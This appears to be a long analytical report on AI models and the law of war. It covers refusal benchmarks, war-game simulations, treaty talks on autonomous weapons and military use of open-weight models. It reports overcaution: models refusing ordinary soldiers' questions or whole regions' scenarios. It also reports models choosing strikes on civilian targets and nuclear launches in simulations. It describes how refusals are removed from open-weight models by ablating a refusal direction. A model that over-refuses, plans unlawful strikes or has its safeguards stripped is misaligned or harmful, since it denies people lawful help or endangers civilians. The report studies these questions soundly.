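Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, tested the easiest cases. They took the 161 rules in the ICRC's study of customary law and wrote 322 requests that plainly break them, such as how to terrorise civilians into submission or whether guards may flog prisoners as a deterrent. They put each request once to eight models, with no follow-up, and had three AI models vote on whether each answer was a refusal.

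Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused all 322 requests. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 99%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 95%, and Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 about 93%. Mistral Large refused the fewest, 89%, and answered the other 36. All eight models date from late 2024 or early 2025 and are now outdated. Models from American, French and Chinese companies refused much the same requests, as one would expect where the law is not in dispute. For example, no army claims a right to flog prisoners of war, so a model that refuses to help with it doesn't deny anyone a lawful option.

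A perfect score can partly reflect a general reluctance to discuss war. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 66% of harmless prompts. After Mavi and colleagues added a standing instruction listing what the law of armed conflict and human rights law forbid and require, it answered 94%. A defence ministry could add such an instruction to its own settings without retraining the model.

The instruction also made models more likely to explain their refusals. The share of requests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused with a reason rose from 25% to 98%, but for o3-mini it rose only from 8% to 32%. An officer who reads "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" cannot tell whether the obstacle is the law, the supplier's policy or the wording of the request. Models can also cite the wrong body of law. Asked about flogging prisoners, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the right answer but cited the US Constitution's Eighth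 Amendment and the UN Convention against Torture instead of the Geneva Conventions.

Models that refuse to commit a crime when asked directly may still choose one while planning. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated air crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, which are also outdated. In each run, one model played six anonymous nations for 14 turns. Each nation could take three actions a turn from a menu of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to strikes on hospitals and refugee camps. Llama 3.1 struck at least one civilian target in two-thirds of its runs, Gemini 2.5 in a sixth, and GPT-4o in about a third, even though GPT-4o had refused nearly all of Mavi's requests.

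These shares make the behaviour look worse than it was, because a run could contain up to 252 actions and Llama 3.1 averaged 3.5 strikes on civilian targets. Half the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall concedes may have encouraged aggression. But the average expected death toll of a strike on a civilian or dual-use target also rose as the crises went on, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall derived those tolls from a few historical attacks, so they are useful for comparison but not as forecasts. The increase is a reason to test models over long tasks, since a single question would not reveal it.

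### Soldiers' everyday questions

Models differ much more in how they respond to questions about ordinary military work. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), US Army veterans wrote 221 questions that soldiers commonly ask but that a model might treat as unsafe. The public model that answered the fewest answered 1.5%, or about three questions, and the one that answered the most answered 66.7%.

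| Model | Share of the 221 questions answered |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 58.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 28.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% |

A Chinese model answered the most questions from American soldiers, but another Chinese model, Qwen, answered fewer than Claude or Llama, so the developer's nationality does not explain the ranking. The law does not explain it either, because every model received the same questions. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut its answer rate from 58% to 17%, a bigger change than most legal disputes between allies would justify.

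FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds models for the military and benefits if buyers think ordinary models refuse too much. They looked for questions that models were likely to refuse, so the rates do not show how often a soldier would meet a refusal in everyday use. The rates also describe the models only as their suppliers offered them, because anyone who holds a model's parameters can remove many of its refusals.

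Another American test produced almost no refusals. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about US military rules, and no model refused more than nine (1.7%). Reported accuracy ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B, a small model, to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Most of these models are outdated too, and the newest, such as GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are from 2025.

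GPT-5 Mini answered 3.5% of the veterans' questions, but it refused none of the multiple-choice questions and got 94.3% of them right. The tests' designs explain much of the gap. Johns and colleagues checked their multiple-choice questions for violent content to avoid setting off safety filters, and a model only had to choose A, B or C. The veterans asked for full answers to questions picked for their sensitivity. A supplier could therefore truthfully cite one test to tell an army that the model hardly ever refuses, and the other to tell the public that it nearly always does.

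Some refusals seemed to depend on vocabulary, even with the violence removed. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B declined questions about weapons control status, the orders that tell a unit when it may fire. Johns and colleagues suspect that words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" caused these refusals. A soldier who asks when an order forbids firing may use the same words as one who wants to fire, so a filter that reacts to those words can block advice on restraint.

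### Staying within the law after agreeing to help

A model can also agree to help and then recommend something unlawful. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in January and February 2026 on 136 scenarios built from real conflicts since 1945. Each model played a commander and drafted a plan. The compliance score is the share of legal constraints that a model's plans met, counting only the scenarios it answered.

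| Model | Scenarios refused | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18.4% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.4% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2.9% | 79.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.7% | 38.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 1.5% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5% | 31.0% |

A buyer cannot use a model's refusal rate as a measure of its legal reliability. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as many scenarios as Claude Opus 4.6 and still broke the law more often when it answered. Li and colleagues go further and conclude that refusals are completely decoupled from compliance. Their figures do not support so strong a claim, since the three models that refused most also had the three highest compliance scores. That may be because the makers of those models invested more in every kind of training.

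One scenario, modelled on the 2008 battle for Chad's capital, shows how a plan can cite the law without complying with it. Rebels hold a six-storey building beside a maternity hospital that shelters more than 800 people, and the building would fall on the hospital if it collapsed. DeepSeek-V3.2's plan referred to proportionality, noted the danger and ruled out tank fire at the building. But it also called for snipers to shoot the fuel cans on rebel vehicles, and Li and colleagues point out that vehicles stood in the courtyard next to the hospital.

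Most violations occurred because the model failed to notice a constraint. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned 90% of the constraints that applied, while Llama 3.2 3B mentioned only 25%. Across the nine models, those that noticed more constraints also complied more. In the five models with a reasoning mode, letting the model reason before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points. These results are encouraging for armies, because a standing instruction can list constraints for the model to check.

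Test results from a data centre may not hold on a battlefield computer, because engineers often store a model's parameters less precisely to fit it on a small machine. When Li and colleagues compressed Llama 3.2 3B from 16 bits per parameter to four, its compliance score fell from 31% to 7.5%. Its score for tactical quality fell from 0.17 to 0.10, a much smaller proportional drop. The model scored poorly even before compression, and larger models may lose less.

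Even the model with the best score would make many errors at wartime speed. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) reports that the United States credits AI systems with generating about 1,000 targets a day in the war with Iran. If a model respected 92% of constraints and each target involved one, it would make about 80 unlawful recommendations a day. Routine targets are probably easier than scenarios written around legal dilemmas, so the true number might be far lower, but someone would still have to find the unlawful recommendations among the 1,000.

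### Refusals that follow the region

All three closed models in the WARBENCH test (those whose parameters are not public) refused the scenarios drawn from the Arab-Israeli conflict. No model refused any of the 13 scenarios from the former Soviet Union, although Li and colleagues say these were just as violent and involved equally hard humanitarian choices. They had replaced country names with labels such as "Nation A", so the models must have reacted to other details. Li and colleagues attribute the refusals to policy filters for politically sensitive topics, which is plausible, but they did not test this by moving the same battle from one region to another.

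The absence of refusals across the 13 post-Soviet scenarios could be due to chance. A model that refused scenarios at random 8.1% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6's overall rate, would refuse none of 13 about a third of the time (0.919^13 ≈ 0.33). For GPT-5.4 Pro, which refused more often, the probability is about 7%. Chance is a less likely explanation for three companies' models all refusing scenarios about the same conflict.

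Drinkall changed only the region, setting the same crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. The number of strikes on civilian targets did not differ significantly between the three. Gemini 2.5 attacked dual-use objects, such as ports and power stations, 1.8 times as often in the Middle East as in the South China Sea, but most such comparisons showed no clear effect. With only ten runs for each model in each region, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Drinkall also counted the strikes that models chose, not the requests they refused, so the experiment does not contradict the WARBENCH result.

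Refusals based on region are unrelated to which treaties an army has joined. If the pattern holds, an Israeli or Egyptian planner could be refused help with a lawful plan while a Ukrainian or Russian planner got help with an unlawful one. Political subjects can also lead to refusals, even when the question involves no violence. In the multiple-choice test by Johns and colleagues, Qwen 3 Next 80B declined questions about the law of neutrality, which governs states that stay out of a war.

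The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews content decisions at Meta, found a similar pattern with speech. It asked models to satirise or justify violence and compared places with permissive and restrictive speech laws. The models largely refused in both, so users got little more help where the law was more permissive.

### Whose law the tests apply

Researchers disagree on whether a refusal is a good result. Mavi and colleagues counted it as a success, Johns and colleagues counted it as an error, and Li and colleagues recorded it separately. A model that refused everything would score 100% on the first test and zero on the second. The researchers also differ on what they treat as the law.

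| Test | What counts as lawful or legitimate | Why a state might object |
|---|---|---|
| Mavi and colleagues | The ICRC's 161 customary rules | The United States does not accept all of them as custom |
| Johns and colleagues | Three US military documents | Allies have their own manuals and treaties |
| Li and colleagues | Checklists by three unnamed experts in military law | States have no agreed checklist for proportionality |
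| Drinkall | A fixed label for each type of target | An object's status depends on how the enemy uses it |
| FitzGerald and colleagues | What US Army veterans consider a legitimate question | Other armies may not permit what the question is about |

Mavi and colleagues relied on the ICRC, which matters least for plain violations like the ones they chose. But the list of rules includes some that are disputed, such as the one on environmental damage, so a refusal that counts as correct in the test might be wrong for an American planner.

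The answers in *ARMOR 2025* come from the Pentagon's law of war manual, a Marine Corps training text and the Joint Ethics Regulation. Some questions are not about fighting, such as one on how quickly officials must report on a general's financial disclosure. Others have answers that any US ally would accept. For example, one question describes a strike likely to cause 15 civilian casualties, and the correct option restates the proportionality rule and the duty to take precautions. A model can pick that option by recognising the rule, without judging whether 15 casualties would be excessive.

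The answer key would matter more on a point where states disagree. If a question asked whether forces may attack a civilian bomb maker at home, a model would have to give the American answer to be marked correct, even if a Danish officer was using it. A model that declined to answer because it did not know which country's law applied would also lose the mark. Johns and colleagues, funded by the US Office of Naval Research, list rules from outside the United States as future work.

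An answer key can also go out of date. The Marine Corps text is from 2020, three years before the Pentagon reversed its position on presuming that people are civilians. Johns and colleagues tie each question to a single document, which keeps the answers clear but would not reveal a conflict between an old training text and the current manual. AI models drafted the questions from these documents and people checked them, so the checkers may have caught misread clauses but missed ones the Pentagon had since replaced.

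Li and colleagues had a harder task because their scenarios require judgement. Three experts broke each legal principle into items that a judge can check, including a comparison of expected civilian harm with military advantage. Disproportionate force was the largest category, at 38% of the violations they found, and is also the one on which commanders and lawyers disagree most. The experts' nationalities are not public. If all three had trained in one country, the compliance scores would partly measure agreement with that country's lawyers.

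GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 then applied the checklists. All three were also among the models tested, and finished second, first and fourth respectively. The checklists limit favouritism but cannot rule it out. To check the method, Li and colleagues compared five AI judges with human experts on 27 scenarios. On average, the judges matched the experts 89% of the time with the checklist and 71% without it. They wrongly condemned 6% of lawful decisions with it and about 20% without it. The published rates imply a sample of only 13 lawful decisions, but the result still suggests that a model without a checklist will condemn some attacks that specialists consider lawful.

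Drinkall avoided such judgements by labelling every target in advance. He classed hospitals, refugee camps and commercial airports as civilian, and bridges, ports and power stations as dual-use. He did not treat strikes on dual-use targets as unlawful in themselves. A fixed label is safe to use for a refugee camp but less so for an airport, which would still be labelled civilian if the enemy started flying troops through it.

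FitzGerald and colleagues used no legal text. The veterans' experience is good evidence of what American soldiers ask, but it does not show that a German soldier could lawfully act on the answers. The company has not published the 221 questions, so outside lawyers cannot check whether doing so would be lawful.

Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey object more broadly to tests like these. They write that the tests companies run before releasing a model do not cover international law or military decision support, and that a fixed set of questions reveals little about hurried staff working under orders, who may approve whatever is on the screen. They want states to test the whole arrangement, including the data, the interface, the officers and the pace of work. They are right that a good score on a fixed test cannot clear a system for use, but a bad score is still informative,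 because a model that fails to identify a hospital in an untimed exercise is unlikely to identify it in a busy headquarters.

Military testing can also measure the wrong thing. The Pentagon reported that in an Army exercise, an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97%. Shoker and Dorsey reply that faster validation isn't necessarily accurate.

### Changing only the officer's country

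No published experiment appears to give a model the same military request while changing only the country of the officer who sends it. That would be the most direct test of whether refusals follow the law that binds the user. Drinkall left the use of named countries to future work, and the closest newer studies vary something other than the officer's country.

Several studies vary the language of the prompt. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested models in simulated nuclear crises in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. In the most desperate scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of the English runs, 57% of the French and 43% of the Japanese. Five other models launched in nearly every condition, whatever the language. *PowerBench* (2026) compares how often 24 models refuse "power-shifting" requests in eight languages. Language is a poor substitute for nationality,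 because a Canadian officer may write in French and a Japanese officer in English. But the nuclear result suggests that two allies who each used their own language could get different advice from the same model, even if their law were the same.

The institution a model is told it serves can also affect what it refuses. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested this on small models. Telling Llama 3.1 8B that it worked for a supreme court raised its refusals of prompts about violence from 15% to 40% in French and from 13% to 54% in German, while Qwen 3 hardly changed. Naming a defence ministry in a model's settings might likewise change what it refuses, even if the ministry's lawyers had added no rule.

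Other studies vary the country but do not isolate the effect of the law of war. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) changes only the country or group that a political request concerns, and finds that refusals shift when China is the subject. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) tests ten models on requests that are illegal under Chinese or American domestic law. The researchers built the two sets of requests from different countries' court cases, so a difference in refusals could come from the crimes rather than the law.

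Landmines would suit a proper experiment because the treaties give clear answers. A researcher could ask a model where an Estonian brigade should lay anti-personnel mines, then make the same request for a German brigade. A model that refused both requests would be reacting to the topic, and one that helped with both would be overlooking Germany's treaty obligations. If it helped only the Estonians, it might be following the law or merely associating Estonia with self-defence against Russia.

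Changing the date of the order could distinguish between the last two explanations. Estonia was still bound by the Ottawa Convention in November 2025, so a model that follows the law should treat an Estonian order to lay mines that month differently from one in January 2026. Some models will have finished training before Estonia left, so the researcher should state in half the requests whether the treaty still binds Estonia, to distinguish ignorance from refusal. Telling a refusal rate of 10% from one of 20% with reasonable confidence would require about 200 different requests for each country, more than the whole of WARBENCH.

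## China and Russia: their stated positions, and models that anyone can download

China and Russia have joined Additional Protocol I, so in principle a model that refused whatever the Protocol forbids would suit them better than it would suit the Pentagon. But both governments interpret their duties in ways that leave them a good deal of freedom.

### What China would ban

China has supported a treaty on autonomous weapons, at least in principle, for ten years. *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* to a 2016 review conference backed a binding protocol like the one that bans blinding laser weapons. In it, China warned that autonomous weapons cannot effectively tell soldiers from civilians. Two years later, China proposed a narrow definition with five features, as *China's position on autonomous weapons* recounts. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*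 (2022) uses the same five features to define an "unacceptable" weapon and suggests banning weapons that have all of them. The last column of the table gives examples of weapons the ban would not cover, though the examples are not China's.

| Feature | Meaning | A weapon without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | A drone that only jams radios |
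| Autonomy | No person intervenes or has control at any point in the task | A drone that an operator steers to the area before it picks a target |
| Impossible to terminate | Nobody can stop it once it has started | A drone that obeys a recall signal |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | A gun that fires only at people carrying rifles |
| Evolution | It learns by itself and expands its functions "in a degree exceeding human expectations" | A drone whose software stays fixed after launch |

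China's ban would not cover a swarm of armed drones that chose its own targets in a city and mistook one civilian in five for a fighter, if its operators could recall it. The fourth feature also makes the ban nearly redundant, because customary law already forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. Few generals would want a weapon with the fifth feature, since it would grow beyond what they expected of it. Negotiators could also add more conditions, because the paper says that the features of an unacceptable weapon are "not limited to" these five.

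China describes an acceptable weapon as one that people always control and can suspend at any time, and that complies with the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. A missile that chooses among several radars and cannot be recalled fits neither this description nor China's description of an unacceptable weapon. China would regulate acceptable weapons but let each country decide on its own measures.

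The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) concludes that the definition leaves out many systems China is developing, and that China's idea of control is closer to supervising a weapon than to approving each target. China discloses very little about its legal reviews of new weapons, so outsiders cannot check how it applies even this standard.

China has also been careful about timing. In 2024 it supported a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe", and in November 2025 it abstained when 156 states voted at the UN for urgent work on one. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted that month, called for a balance between "legitimate military security needs and humanitarian concerns". China can support a treaty based on its own definition because such a treaty would prohibit almost nothing it wants to build, and a model trained on that definition would refuse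 very little.

### Russia and Ukraine's power grid

Russia sees no need for a new treaty on autonomous weapons, holding that existing international law already covers them fully and needs no updating. It made this case in a 2022 working paper on how international law applies to these weapons, which is covered in *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), a guide from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Russia also argues that machines may make fewer mistakes than human operators, and that each state should choose its own methods of control.

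Russia is right that existing law applies to autonomous weapons. In 2019, Russia and the other states discussing these weapons in Geneva adopted 11 principles, one of which affirms this. But each government applies the law to its own forces, and Russia's attacks on Ukraine's electricity supply show how much a government's own judgment can matter.

On 10 October 2022 Russia began a campaign of missile and drone strikes on Ukrainian power stations and substations. President Vladimir Putin presented the first strikes as a response to an explosion that damaged the bridge to Crimea two days earlier. The Russian defence ministry has usually described the targets as energy facilities that supply Ukraine's arms industry. In April 2024 Putin made both arguments, saying that the strikes were a response to Ukrainian attacks on Russian energy sites and that they also affected Ukraine's military industry.

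Unlike Britain, Russia has no reservation on reprisals, so retaliation does not make its attacks on civilian objects lawful. The argument about the arms industry is more serious, because a power station that supplies a tank factory can be a military objective. Under the US *Law of War Manual*, power stations usually qualify, and a US-led coalition bombed Iraq's grid in 1991. Ukraine similarly defends strikes on refineries by pointing to the fuel they make for Russian tanks.

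Judges at the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes, have so far rejected Russia's account. They have issued arrest warrants for four men over strikes between October 2022 and March 2023. On 5 March 2024 they issued warrants for Sergei Kobylash, who commanded Russia's long-range aviation during the strikes, and Viktor Sokolov, who commanded the Black Sea Fleet. On 24 June they added Sergei Shoigu, who was defence minister during the strikes, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff.

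The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that Russian forces had directed strikes at civilian objects. For any installations that may have been military objectives, they found that the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The court's statute requires "clearly excessive" harm, a higher bar than the Protocol's "excessive". A warrant still requires much less proof than a conviction. Russia, which like the United States is not a member of the court, calls the warrants void.

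If a substation sends 5% of its power to an arms factory and 95% to homes and hospitals in January, supplying the factory may make the substation a military objective, but the harm to patients and freezing families still counts in the proportionality assessment. A model that refused to treat any power station as a target would be stricter than the law. One that accepted every station with a military customer would omit the proportionality assessment, which the judges relied on for those installations.

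The request may also look innocent. A Russian planner could ask which ten substations would black out most of a region if they failed, and a Ukrainian engineer could ask the same thing to decide which transformers to protect first. A model that refused would fail the engineer, and it would stop the planner only if the planner had no other model to use.

### The draft text on human judgement and control

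Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) describes more than a decade of talks with limited progress. According to a United Nations transcript, the convention's expert group adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible instrument on 4 September 2026, but did not decide whether that instrument would be binding.

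The elements begin by describing the weapons they cover. A draft from the previous December, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), refers to a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The group's chair later explained that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A gun that normally waits for an officer's approval would therefore seem to be covered if it could also fire without that approval.

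According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair also said that the description covers a weapon if officers specify only a class of targets, such as tanks, and the weapon works out which objects to attack, but not if officers pick out a particular enemy formation for it to attack.

The August draft prohibits using these weapons where an attacker cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. It requires human judgement and control, with specific measures to achieve this, and says that the systems should be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In the ICRC's view (2026), the prohibition and the technical requirements put into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks.

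Turkey put its interpretation on record before the group adopted the text. It reads "must" in the draft as a reminder of duties that a state already has, which for Turkey do not include those under Additional Protocol I. Turkey also said that human control need not be constant or direct, and that a weapon may perform autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has authorised in advance. On that reading, an officer could approve an area, a type of target and a time limit in the morning and still be exercising human control over a strike in the afternoon.

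Even some supporters of stronger rules would not require a person to approve every shot. Ermert (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that Jeroen van der Vlugt, chief information officer of the Dutch defence ministry, called the rule that a human must trigger the weapon outdated even for conventional systems. Governments can therefore all accept the phrase "human judgement and control" while disagreeing about whether a person must approve each target or only the plan. An engineer training a model to insist on human control would have to choose between those meanings.

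The draft would also not cover the main reported military use of language models, which is proposing targets to an officer. A model used this way does not engage the targets, so it is not an autonomous weapon under this description. Blanchard and Goussac had urged governments to consider the risks common to all AI used in decisions about force, but the Geneva group's mandate covered only weapons.

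### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Most governments wanted to turn these elements into a treaty. In a UN General Assembly committee on 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for negotiations on an instrument and nine abstained. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

The resolution alone could not start negotiations, because the parties to the weapons convention had to agree on a mandate. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol during 2027, over 25 days of meetings (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, suggested 2028 instead. Halfway through the November conference, the campaign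 group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

NATO allies disagreed about a treaty. Belgium helped lead the campaign for one, while Britain, France and Germany preferred a non-binding agreement, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The same summary lists European and NATO states among those willing to accept a new protocol, so some of the governments that preferred a non-binding agreement may not have been ready to block a treaty. It also lists China and Iran as willing.

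Russia obstructed the conference from the opening Monday, when it blocked the agenda. Diplomats had expected it to object to the EU and other observers speaking, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026). By Friday the delegates were arguing over individual words. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed.

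| Date and time | What the parties would do |
|---|---|
| Schialer's draft, 23 October | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon, 20 November | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that puzzled many delegates |
| Friday night | Work on an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
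| Saturday, 3:30 | Elaborate an instrument by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The conference adopted the weakest version before dawn on 21 November. The parties will spend two more years working on an instrument, but they have not decided whether it will be a treaty or voluntary guidelines, and any party can veto either. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the secretary-general had hoped for more, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

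Russia did the most to weaken the mandate. It refused to accept the word "negotiate" and reportedly objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly claimed to lack instructions from Moscow. Løvold's account was published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but diplomats gave the Guardian a similar one. They accused Russia of filibustering and said that the American delegates had looked for a compromise.

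The United States still opposed a binding treaty. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch criticised an American proposal to take five years over a mandate, and Løvold reports that American and Russian delegates had weakened the text earlier in the week. Israel's part is less well documented. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) lists Israel, the United States and Russia as opponents of binding rules, which fits Israel's vote in October.

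An AI supplier looking for an international standard of human control would find a text that every party accepted in September without having to say whether it would be binding. The consensus ended in November, when most states asked for a binding version.

### Voluntary declarations

Some of the main military powers have not endorsed even non-binding texts. At the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 80 states represented signed the recommendations to assess the risks of military AI more closely and to document decisions so that somebody remains accountable. Germany signed, but the United States and China did not. More than 50 governments endorsed a 2023 political declaration on military AI launched by the United States, but China and Russia did not.

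A state might refuse a voluntary text because it may later become law. Turkey raised this concern in Geneva when it accepted the elements on the understanding that they should not be a step towards a binding instrument. A supplier would learn little from a signature in any case, since a promise to document decisions does not settle which trucks or power stations an army may attack.

### Llama and DeepSeek in rival armies

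Rival militaries can use the same software even if they follow different rules. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters, so anyone can download it, run it on private computers and change it. Researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) adapted one of Meta's Llama models, which were then the best-known American open-weight models.

Reuters reported on 1 November 2024 that six Chinese researchers had described a military chatbot called ChatBIT in a paper that June. Two of their three institutions belonged to the PLA's Academy of Military Science. The researchers further trained an early Llama model of 13 billion parameters to gather and process intelligence and to answer questions for operational decisions. They used about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a small amount for this kind of training. They said they hoped to apply the system to planning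 and command decisions later.

It is less certain that Chinese forces ever used ChatBIT. The paper did not say whether the model was in service, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities. Ermert later listed ChatBIT among examples of operational systems from an international commission's report, but gave no details of its use. The paper is good evidence that military researchers could adapt an American model without Meta's consent, but much weaker evidence about the armed forces as a whole.

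Meta's usage policy at the time banned military uses, and the company called any use by the PLA unauthorised. On 4 November, three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would allow US national security agencies and their contractors to use Llama. It gave similar permission to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In September 2025 it added NATO and other allies, including France, Germany and Japan. Armies without Meta's permission can still download the same parameters.

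China also has strong open-weight models. In October 2025 Reuters described research papers, patents and procurement records that connect China's military, the PLA, to DeepSeek's models. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to carry out combat-support tasks autonomously. Reuters found a dozen PLA procurement notices from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours.

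A procurement notice shows that an army wants something, but not that the army has received it or that it works. Norinco and the university also both had reasons to exaggerate. Still, the documents are varied enough that parts of the Chinese military are probably at least experimenting with these models. There is less public evidence about Russian forces.

### Why a licence or a refusal does not bind a rival

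Meta cannot see how someone in Beijing uses a model they have downloaded, and it cannot delete their copy. It could sue for breach of its licence, but a Chinese court is unlikely to order the army to stop using the model at an American company's request.

Chinese licences are no more reliable as a limit on military use. DeepSeek's original licence for its V3 model, released in December 2024, prohibited military use "in any way". A month later the company released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that does not restrict how people use the software. An army could therefore use R1 without breaching its licence.

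Anyone with a copy of a model can also remove its trained refusals. Arditi and colleagues showed how in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They compared models' average internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. The difference was a direction in the model's internal numbers closely associated with refusing. When they altered the parameters so that the model could no longer use this direction, it stopped refusing most harmful requests and lost little of its general ability. The method worked on 13 open-weight chat models, including versions of Llama and Qwen.

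An army may not need even that much effort to remove a model's refusals. Further training for an ordinary task can weaken them by accident, and the ChatBIT researchers had to train Llama further anyway. Meta has also usually published a base version of each Llama model, which it has not trained to act as an assistant or to refuse. The WARBENCH results suggest that some Chinese models may have few refusals to remove.

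Users can remove a refusal from an open-weight model, so it mainly restrains those who choose to keep it. In a closed model, a refusal restrains the supplier's customers, most of whom are likely to be allies. If an American company trained its closed model never to rank power stations as targets, a German planner might lose help with a lawful strike while a Russian planner used an open-weight model with any such refusal removed.

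This supports the Pentagon's complaint about suppliers' limits only where those limits are stricter than the law. The law of armed conflict does not let a state abandon its basic duties because its enemy has broken them. Russia's strikes on Ukrainian cities, for example, do not entitle Ukraine to bomb Russian apartment blocks.

### Why a rival might keep some limits

A military that can remove every limit may still want some of them. Commanders need weapons that obey orders, and a drone that attacks targets nobody chose may hit their own troops or start a fight they wanted to avoid. China describes an acceptable weapon as one that people can suspend at any time, which fits this interest. A government that worries about its officers' loyalty has another reason to keep software from acting without approval from above.

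Fear of the other side's response can restrain an army in a similar way. An army that uses software to hunt medical teams can expect attacks on its own medics, and one that kills prisoners gives enemy soldiers a reason not to surrender. This restraint depends on each side being able to hurt the other, and even then it can fail. Ukraine's strikes on Russian refineries did not stop Russia from attacking the Ukrainian grid, and Putin cited them as a justification.

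Officers also have personal reasons to be careful. The International Criminal Court's warrants for Kobylash, Sokolov, Shoigu and Gerasimov make travel risky for them in countries that cooperate with the court. If a commander ordered engineers to remove a limit on attacking hospitals, the order and the altered model could become evidence of intent at a later trial. But the risk of prosecution deters commanders only if they expect investigators to obtain the records and a court to try them. Russian generals have little reason to expect either while their government protects them.

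These motives give an army much more reason to keep limits that protect its own troops, commanders or chain of command than limits that protect enemy civilians. A Russian general has good reason to keep a limit that stops a drone from attacking Russian vehicles, but hardly any to keep one that stops a model from ranking Ukrainian substations as targets.

Rivals have found it easier to agree when both fear the same accident. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, in the week of the Geneva conference, Xi and Donald Trump discussed human control over autonomous weapons, according to the American account in Bot Mutiny. The two governments could make the nuclear statement without agreeing on what counts as a military objective or how many civilian deaths are excessive, but it gave neither side a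 way to inspect the other's software.

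## Ways to build one model for several legal systems

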